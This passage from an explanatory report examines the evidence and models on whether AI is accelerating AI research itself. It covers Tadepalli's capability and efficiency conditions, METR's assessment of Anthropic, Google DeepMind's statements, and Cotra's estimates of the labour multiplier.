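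Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that this calculation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and their speed limits the research as a whole. If only capability improves, a lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough.

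By Tadepalli's central estimate, capability improves about 3.5 times as fast as it needs to pass this test. But this relies on METR's time horizons, which may be growing faster than the horizons on real work inside the labs. Efficiency only just passes, because each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the test requires a factor of at least 2.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs across their published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli points out that this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. No simulation produced a sustained acceleration with the slowest fifth of the efficiency rates, while 85 per cent did with the fastest fifth. Patel and Han's rate of 1.6 times a year would put the return at about 0.5, well below what is needed.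 The model also leaves out the compute for experiments, so the conditions are harder to meet in reality than in the model.

An acceleration may also be temporary, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI improves only one of two processes that each take half of the compute in a training run, the total gain cannot exceed a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results quickly and with few resources, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

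Nobody has data on what would happen if AI took over all of the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after that, or about five years of progress at the ordinary rate. The post is explicitly speculative, and a gain that large is possible only if limited compute for experiments slows research fairly little.

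### How much AI has sped up research so far

There are few measured cases of AI finding a faster way to train models. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It found a 23 per cent speedup for one of the kernels used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

In the labs' own tests, models are similarly strong on narrow problems with a clear score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program or training run more efficient, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

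Most other figures measure how much work researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, especially if experiments are the bottleneck. Surveys of staff have other problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to assess risk and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

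In October 2026, around the release of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

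The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu was describing his own company's products in an interview. But both can be true, because steady progress requires growing research effort, and AI could be supplying much of the increase.

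The strongest evidence of an acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

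Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public part relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, where the growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

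A single large jump could also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would be consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged growth rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. But those models cover only a short period, and it took several years before anyone could tell the jump from CPUs to GPUs apart from the faster growth that followed.

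If the doubling is real, AI must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally and ρ is zero, the labour required rises with the square of that speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at the faster rate, which raises Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

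If ρ is −0.4, as in manufacturing, the same speed-up in methods would take 5 to 22 times the labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find. A tenfold increase in labour is therefore compatible with either side of the argument about experiments. The two sides differ much more about the next tenfold increase, which would speed up improvement in methods by a further factor of 3.2 if ρ is zero, but only 1.6 if ρ is −0.4.
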